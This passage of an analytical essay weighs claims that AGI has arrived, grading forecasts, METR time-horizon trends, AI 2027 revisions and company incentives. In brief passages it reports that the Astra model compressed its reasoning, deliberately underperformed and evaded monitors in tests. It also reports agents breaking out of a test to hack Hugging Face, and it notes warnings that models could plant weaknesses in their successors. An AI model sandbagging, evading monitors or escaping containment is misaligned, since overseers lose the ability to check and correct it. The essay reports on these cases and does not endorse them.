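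"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part to meet. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that deciding which work is valuable is itself "a value judgement". Even if wages settle that question, physical work remains. Let p be the share of all paid work that needs a body. A system without one can pass the halfway mark only if it outperforms people at this share of the rest:

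required share of non-physical work = 0.5 / (1 − p)

If p were 0.2, the system would have to be better at 62.5% of non-physical work. If p were 0.4, it would need about 83%. At 0.5 or above, software alone could not meet the definition. These values of p are only illustrations, since many jobs mix both kinds of work, but they show that "most" is a difficult standard for a model that can do only non-physical work.

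On the published evidence, Astra does not meet the charter's definition. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", the wording TNW used in its report on Brockman. Johnson asked which humans that meant and what the systems had to be smarter at. Nobody can say whether Astra meets that definition until OpenAI answers.

### Breadth, reliability and supervision

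Brockman's best argument is that one model, Astra, is strong in so many fields. It can lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return, build a game and find previously unknown security flaws. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Doing all of this took a very general system, even though a specialised program can beat people at any one of these tasks.

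New mathematics is the most impressive part of the case that AGI has arrived, because the answers were not in any textbook. Axios reported that Astra helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Sceptics had said that language models could not make discoveries like these. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof can be checked step by step without physical experiments.

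Walsh remained unconvinced and promised to eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but such failures would matter little under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at paid work. They would matter more under Demis Hassabis's definition, which requires every cognitive ability that people have.

Researchers have tried to make that kind of definition measurable. A team that included Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio divided intelligence into ten areas and gave GPT-5 an "AGI score" of 57%, according to Kahn. Researchers at Google DeepMind also chose ten abilities, but suggested that an AGI should at least match the median person in all ten. That rule is much stricter, because a model that was far better than people in nine areas but forgot everything it learned would fail despite its high average. GPT-5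 came out a year before Astra, so its score isn't evidence that Astra falls short of AGI.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a list of ten tasks, including laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the idea of matching a "well-educated adult" concrete. The video game is a fair test of that, and results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would do well at it. But hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, so some items on the list test for more than ordinary human ability.

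Reliability is a more serious problem for Brockman's claim than any missing ability. OpenAI reported that Astra made things up in 4.2% of cases on an internal test, down from 12.2% for Sol. Artificial Analysis found a fall from 92% to 51% on its own test. The two tests measure different things, so a customer can't use either to predict how often Astra will get an invoice wrong. According to Live Science, OpenAI changed its published figure to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, saw such changes as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which means running a test repeatedly with small adjustments to get the best score.

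They have a point, but one of the changes that drew attention was harmless. A draft sent to reporters gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which was its adapter score at maximum effort. The final announcement gave the high-effort score, 99.9%. OpenAI chose the higher number, but the lowest of the six scores was still 96.7%.

Live Science also reported that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, a surprising result if Astra had reached AGI. But a model's rank on the index depends on which tests are included. When Artificial Analysis published a revised version on 7 September, Astra moved from the middle of the field to a tie for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so we can't use the index to determine whether a model has reached AGI.

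Agents also need supervision. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours", though this was only one task. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, tried Astra and told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do on his own. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's models. That is a fair complaint about efficiency, but an employer choosing between a model and a person would care more about the price and quality of the work.

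Supervising Astra may also be harder than supervising Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had learned to compress its written reasoning, which leaves less for a person or a monitoring program to check. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Astra sometimes deliberately underperformed or evaded the monitors, although it broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. Greater ability does not make a system more autonomous in practice if its owners can't trust it to work unsupervised.

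Halperin proposed looking instead at real interest rates (rates after inflation). If investors expected AGI to make the economy grow much faster, people would want to borrow more and save less, and real rates would rise. His rule of thumb is that they rise by one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they barely moved when Astra came out. He also cited the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term American government bond yields tended to fall slightly around major model releases. Investors can be wrong, and interest rates reflect the growth they expect rather than how intelligent they think AI is. If companies took decades to adopt AGI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of AI in general, rates might stay low even after it arrived.

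### Grading the AGI dates

Several forecasts of AGI, or of something close to it, have reached their deadlines or will within months. Each should be judged by the forecaster's own definition and exact wording. The grades are as of early December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020: AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Mid-2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, March 2024: smarter than any single human, "probably" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
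| Musk, April 2024: smarter than the smartest human, within two years at most | April 2026 | Wrong |
| Musk, January 2026: smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | First date very unlikely; second open |
| Amodei, 2023: might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Probably right |
| Amodei, 2024: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No deadline | Not here yet, but "could" leaves nothing to grade |
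| Anthropic's submission, March 2025: "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | No firm deadline | Not here yet; equally hard to grade |
| Anthropic's web post, March 2025: "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not here yet; a few months left |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 "will likely see" systems that work out novel insights | End of 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |
| Brockman, October 2025: AGI in one to three years | October 2026 to October 2028 | Met early in his own opinion, but not under the charter |

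Musk's record is the easiest to judge. By April 2026 AI could beat the best people at some tasks, but it was not generally smarter than the smartest human, since people still had to correct agents during an afternoon's office work. It also fell short if "smarter" meant only better at reasoning, because the best model that spring scored in single digits or lower on puzzle games that ordinary people could solve.

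Amodei's 2023 forecast that a model would seem well educated in an hour's conversation has held up much better. Critics of the 2026 claims complained about reliability, memory and the need for supervision, but hardly any said that a model would seem poorly educated in such a conversation. The forecast's grade is only "probably" because Amodei never said who would judge the model.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI sets a higher bar, though current models already meet some of its conditions. They can use a computer as a remote worker does, and many copies can run at once. The two hardest conditions are surpassing Nobel Prize winners in most fields and working alone for days or weeks. The mathematical results are evidence that models meet the first condition in one field. As for the second, according to Anthropic's own index, Claude did no part of the company's AI research with full autonomy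 in August. The stricter version of the prediction, in Anthropic's web post, could still come true, but the company would have to close that gap in a few months.

Altman's successful forecast was narrow. He said "likely", gave a year, and named an ability that outsiders could look for. His colleague Brockman's forecast was harder to check. In October 2025 Brockman thought AGI was at least a year away, and eleven months later he thought it had arrived. Someone using the charter's definition would say it had not. Because Brockman judged his own forecast by the standard "for me personally", it could not fail.

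### The calls to slow down

In the same weeks that Brockman and Huang announced AGI, several company leaders began to say that progress should slow. When Astra launched, Altman told Axios that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company planned to hold back further scaling until it was more confident it could monitor its models. By the end of September, OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

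Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

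Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. He implied in mid-September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He also said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected; he had forecast an AI "mid-level engineer" for 2025. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, so his disappointment may partly reflect his own company's models.

People who call for a slowdown assume that AI is improving fast, but their calls aren't evidence of how close AGI is. Amodei and Altman had grounds for alarm whether or not AGI was near, because a model that breaks into another company's systems is dangerous even if it can't do most people's jobs.

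The slowdown may also make later forecasts harder to grade. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, Amodei could say that restraint delayed it, while Marcus could say that it was never close. To judge who was right, outsiders would need to know which training runs the companies postponed, for how long, and what results the companies expected. Evaluators working inside the companies could record this at the time, and their record would be far more convincing than an explanation given after a missed date.

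On December 1, Altman told Amazon's AWS re:Invent conference that progress had sped up sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to do so again in 2027. He predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard, 2026). This is consistent with what he said in September, since a company can expect fast progress and still hold back a release. He also said that by the end of 2027, what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed". That prediction is hard to check, because expectations change every year and he did not say what would count as a total change. His earlier goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is much easier to check and falls only a few months later.

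## How forecasters outside the companies changed their dates

At the start of 2026, most outside forecasters expected an automated AI researcher later than Altman's goal of March 2028. By November, several of them thought one would probably exist in 2027. They do not sell AI, but some have other reasons to care about the forecasts, and those who changed their dates the most want companies and governments to pause AI development.

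The most widely quoted outside dates come from four groups. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts that anyone can submit. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent.

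| Forecaster | Event | Date given | When given | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | October 2027 | February 2025 | June 2028 (in June 2026), then September 2027 (in October 2026) |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | July 2032 | February 2025 | November 2030 (in October 2026) |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2023 | 2042 (in December 2024) |
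| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, supposing it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | Spring 2026 | None known |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | Spring 2026 | None known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Automated coder | Late 2029 | December 2025 | Mid-2028 (in April 2026) |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | Before November 2026 | 2027 (in November 2026) |
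| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | 15% chance by the end of 2028 | Before his 2026 update | Just under 30% by the same date |

All the dates except Greenblatt's are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before the date as after it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so useful that a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.

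### Different events and different conditions

The forecast date depends heavily on how the event is defined, as the two Metaculus questions show. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a conversation test, do well on school mathematics and on puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, and play an old video game. The harder question adds, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In October 2026 the median forecasts for the two questions were more than three years apart, although much the same people answered both. Forecasters also put about a 25% chance on weakly general AI having arrived before 23 September 2026. Some may have thought an existing model already qualified, and others may not have updated an old forecast.

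AI Impacts found an even larger gap in its 2023 survey. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which produced the median of 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. The second group had already answered questions about particular jobs, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. The later shift from 2047 to 2042 may be a real change of opinion, but it is small next to the effect of asking the question differently.

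The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 depends on a condition that people often leave out when they quote it. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AGI would arrive if it arrived before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

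That expert's unconditional median would therefore be later than 2050. The definition of AGI was also demanding, because AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas OpenAI's charter covers only "most" valuable work.

The AI Futures Project attaches the opposite kind of condition to its dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. It hadn't always made this clear, and in August 2026 it admitted that some of its forecasters had been assuming something different from what its documents implied. The condition matters more now that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace. If companies hold back training runs, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2029 without proving a forecast of 2027 wrong.

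A Metaculus median also pools the forecasts of about 1,800 people, while Kokotajlo's is his own estimate. A large group's median usually moves more slowly than one person's estimate, partly because many members don't come back to revise their answers.

### METR's time horizon

Many of the shorter forecasts draw on one measurement, METR's time horizon. In the paper that introduced it, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues first timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve is:

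P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long the model runs. A horizon of 40 hours also doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's job for a week. The people METR timed were new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code might finish much sooner. METR (2026) also warned that, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model that improves on the longest tasks can appear to get worse at the 80% level.

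To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. In January 2026 it reported three doubling times from the same measurements: 196 days for a line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023, and 89 days for one starting in 2024. Lines with later starting dates were steeper because recent models had improved faster. The doubling time also depended on the choice of tasks. With its previous set of tasks, METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 109 days for the line starting in 2024.

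A forecast depends greatly on the task length chosen as the threshold. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours and 50 minutes on its older set of tasks, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). From a starting point of five hours, reaching a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, and reaching a 2,000-hour working year takes log2(2,000 / 5), or about 8.6.

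| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Working week | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | August 2026 | January 2028 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2027 | July 2030 |

The fastest and slowest lines reach the working week 11 months apart and the working year two and a half years apart. Each further doubling adds 107 days to the gap.

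So far, the fastest trend line has been the most accurate. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. But Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update put the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about a working week. He gave the doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

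That comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks again. By spring 2026 the best models had gone beyond what the existing tasks could measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Even below that limit, the blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, but titled its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

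### Tests and real research

A computer could check the answers to most of METR's original tasks. The November update added some tasks that need judgment, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

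In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too heavily on tidy tasks. He compared METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own research and concluded that real work was far messier. OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

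Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, METR's formula converts these percentages into rough 50% time horizons of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is far below a working week, so Naam is right about the level, but he is less clearly right about the trend, because these horizons double about every five months, not much more slowly than METR's. His case is stronger at 80% success, where he says OpenAI's horizon barely grew from June to October compared with the forecasts. The same two curves give 80% horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though these estimates extend the curves well beyond the data.

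Companies that want to leave an agent unsupervised will care more about the 80% figure. A lab that can run ten attempts and keep the best may be content with the 50% figure, if it can tell which attempt worked.

### "AI 2027" and its grades

The AI Futures authors did not expect the events in "AI 2027" to happen on schedule. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028, although Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The other authors expected later dates. Critics who treat the title as a firm prediction are being unfair, because the most likely year can still have much less than an even chance, though the title makes that mistake easy.

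Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its first year in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the actual change in each measure with the predicted change, and found that progress on the numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A year of real progress therefore covered about eight months of the scenario. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, so the grade depended partly on the averaging method. They later raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

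The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure was too generous because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. This objection is serious because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. A reply to the post pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's figure. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but customers may pay for many things besides help with research.

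The authors had meanwhile changed their own dates, not always in the same direction, and during 2025 they moved them later. In December Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, well after the equivalent point in the scenario. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, but that models had improved only somewhat faster than before.

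In 2026, forecasters outside the companies moved their dates earlier. Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explained that models had become much better at very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. In April, the AI Futures authors moved their forecast for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028.

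By August they no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They gave more weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the uplift is u, they assumed that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current value at 2, the value needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months:

log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months

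That points to about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo thought the lowest plausible value was about 1.04, based on METR's second study of developers. Starting there would take nearly nine doublings and push the date to 2030. His doubling time drew on surveys of Anthropic's staff in which uplift seemed to rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code, and the project compared that survey's median with a different kind of average from the second, so part of the rise may not be real.

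### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

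Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at AI Futures (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now considered reality five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario on this measure, although in August they had judged it well behind.

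Their calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, which makes their agreement less reassuring. In August Kokotajlo had become more confident because three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues were trying to work out why their model had failed. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

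METR's estimate is also hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If the true speed-up was near the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times (1.3^0.8), which would justify a much smaller revision.

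The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He was puzzled that anybody needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Outsiders had reason to discount what companies said about themselves, but some had discounted it too much. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

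### Expert panels and crowds

Panels of experts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on tests. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel again seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

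This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though not a strong one. An expert who misjudged every benchmark could still be right about AGI if high scores turned out to be poor evidence that AI can do whole occupations. For example, in METR's first trial in 2025, models that did well on programming tests slowed experienced programmers down.

Crowd forecasts have also been too early. The Decoder reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. That January passed without a system that met the question's conditions. The median had already moved to October 2027 by February 2025, and it was June 2028 by June 2026. It then moved more than nine months earlier within four months. The median is a fair summary of current opinion, but it changes too much to be a good basis for a ten-year plan.

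### Comparison with company leaders

The AI Futures Project publishes its old and new dates side by side, including embarrassing ones. Company leaders have rarely done this. Musk's and Hassabis's dates have moved later, Amodei's has stayed roughly the same, and Altman and Huang have changed the milestone or its definition.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 and judged it unlikely to come true. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, then tried to work out what would have to happen along the way. Redwood also wished that Anthropic had named its own milestones, which would have let outsiders see during 2026 whether the company was on schedule and given Anthropic an obvious occasion to change the date.

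## What companies gain or risk by such statements

A forecast that AGI is near can help a company raise money, hire staff, win customers and get politicians' attention. Critics argue that these benefits explain why executives keep making such forecasts.

When AGI arrives matters to investors almost as much as whether it arrives. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year would pay about 66 cents today for a dollar due in three years (1 / 1.15^3), but only 25 cents for a dollar due in ten. If she came to believe that AGI was three years away rather than ten, the same future profits would be worth about 2.7 times as much to her.

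Predicting early dates can also help a company hire. According to The State of AI, a small news site, Anthropic recruits people who take the risk of human extinction seriously. Such people have more reason to join if they think the decisive years are close. As for customers, the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, carried by Boston 25 News, says AI's enormous risk and potential are "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point, because the company presents itself as the careful supplier. In Washington, Anthropic used its forecast of powerful AI by 2027 to support its requests for electricity and for chip controls.

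The timing of some statements has added to the suspicion. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, with its figures on AI-written code and its warning about recursive self-improvement. The Miami Herald wrote that the timing complicated "a clean reading" of the warning. But two events in the same week are weak evidence of a plan, especially at a company that publishes reports often.

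A motive for making a claim makes the claim less informative but doesn't make it false. Suppose an executive would be 90% likely to say AGI was close if it was, and 80% likely to say so if it wasn't. Hearing him say it should multiply a listener's odds that AGI is close by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. The listener would need other evidence to tell whether AGI is close.

It is easier to test whether the executive believes what he says. One test is whether he held the view before he could profit from it. Shane Legg was predicting human-level AI for the 2020s before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so he did not invent the date to attract investors. But people who expect AGI early are more likely to start AI companies, so a founder can be sincere and still too optimistic. Other tests are whether he says the same thing when a false statement could cost him money, and whether he acts on his belief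 at his own expense.

### The contract that put a price on AGI

For several years OpenAI could have gained directly by declaring AGI. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and acquired rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said on its website that these rights covered only pre-AGI technology, and that its own board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

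In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, as OpenAI systems able to generate the maximum total profits the company owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange measure of intelligence, since a system that made great scientific discoveries at a loss might not meet it. But it protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year.

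OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would now include models developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20% according to press reports, until the panel confirmed AGI, so OpenAI still had a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one. In the announcement, the companies did not name the experts or say what standard they would apply.

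In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of its technological progress. A declaration of AGI would therefore no longer end them.

The old terms also gave doubters a motive to dismiss claims of AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare AGI themselves. His point about measurement was reasonable, but his company also stood to lose from such a declaration.

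OpenAI never formally declared AGI during the period when doing so might have saved it money, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that financial incentives drive such claims. It may have held back because it expected a legal fight with a company that supplied much of its computing power. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" about five months after the April change, so the revenue payments can't explain his remark. But he was launching a product, which gave him an ordinary commercial reason to make it.

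### Anthropic's interviews and its prospectus

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, so readers can compare what its leaders told the public with what they told investors.

| Subject | In interviews, essays and reports | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | "More than 80%" of merged code; "pretty much 100%", according to Boris Cherny | Models write "a large and growing share of our code" |
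| Recursive self-improvement | "Starting to happen across the industry", according to Dario Amodei | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |
| Timelines | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet, according to Amodei | An amendment said the company may soon reach its own threshold for sharply faster progress |
| Existential risk | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

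The passage on code appears in a warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models also increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A model that behaved badly while doing this work could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or the training of later models. Anthropic also warned that it could lose track of what was happening in parts of its operations. In June, it had presented AI's share of its code mainly as evidence of how fast the company was moving.

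On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the core of Anthropic's business plan was recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. But Anthropic warned that models could pass their flaws on to their successors in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

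The later amendment went further. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had not found any current model over the threshold, but was still studying the data. The company said it did not expect to be able to let Claude design new leading models safely without meaningful human oversight. It also admitted that it had not always noticed promptly when its progress sped up. That admission is useful because it describes an error in the opposite direction from Amodei's forecast about code, although investors might welcome news of faster progress than the company had realised.

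Anthropic described existential risk more mildly in its prospectus than Amodei does in public. It acknowledged that the concern existed "within our organization", but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned the subject only briefly and understated the danger as its leaders see it. If Anthropic talked about extinction mainly to impress investors, it would probably have used its strongest language in the prospectus, which was written for them. The milder wording is therefore some evidence that the public warnings are sincere, though Anthropic's lawyers had their own reasons to prefer it.

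Anthropic also told investors that its leaders' outspokenness was a risk. It said their statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, regulators and others in the industry, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on one by Politico. The company feared "disproportionate regulatory action", a phrase quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Possible penalties included "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026). Visa restrictions could hurt Anthropic, since the government approved 219 people for skilled-worker visas there between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Even so, the company had no plans to change its behaviour, according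 to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

### Why the prospectus is more careful

American law treats a prospectus much more strictly than an interview. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. An investor who sues over a remark in an interview usually has to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

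The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that are already listed from investor lawsuits over many forward-looking statements, such as forecasts. A company can use this protection if it gave meaningful warnings with the forecast, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, because investors know less about such companies. Nvidia can therefore use the protection for a forecast of next year's sales, but Anthropic could not use it for forecasts in its October prospectus.

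Anthropic still had some protection, because courts often dismiss claims about a forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the Supreme Court also ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead investors if a company hides important facts about the basis for it. A company is therefore much safer saying "We believe AI may soon speed up our research" than "AI will double our speed by June".

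The law therefore makes a prospectus more reliable but often less informative. Anthropic can defend "a large and growing share" more easily than 80%, which depends on imperfect records of who wrote each line of code. Ryan Greenblatt worried that criticism would lead executives to avoid specific predictions, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them an even stronger reason to avoid them.

Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks, because a warning can protect them in court and a missing one can hurt them. The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 in Anthropic's filing, or 28%. SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list is long even by that standard, but its length reflects lawyers' caution as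 well as executives' beliefs.

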